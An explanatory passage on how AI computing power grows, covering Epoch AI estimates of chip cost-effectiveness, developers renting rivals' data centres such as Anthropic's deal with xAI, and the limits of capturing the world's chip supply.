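Most of the recent growth in computing power has come from buying more chips. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. In a year when total computing power triples, better chips account for a factor of 1.3, and greater spending and other changes account for the remaining factor of 2.3. If chips improved twice as fast, gaining 69% a year, and spending grew as before, total computing power would grow by a factor of 3.9 instead of 3. That is a substantial gain, but well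 short of doubling the pace of AI progress.

A developer in a hurry can also get more computing power by taking over chips that others are using. Epoch AI thinks the five best-equipped AI developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay its rival xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of one data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of another. Renting an existing data centre avoids the wait for new chips to be designed and made, and in a race it may also take capacity away from a competitor.

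But labs can take over only a limited supply of chips. In Epoch AI's illustration, two leading labs that start with 20% of the world's computing power and increase their share by a third each year would have about 80% within five years. After that, their computing power could grow only about as fast as the chip industry's output, and better chip design would be one of the few ways left to speed up that growth.
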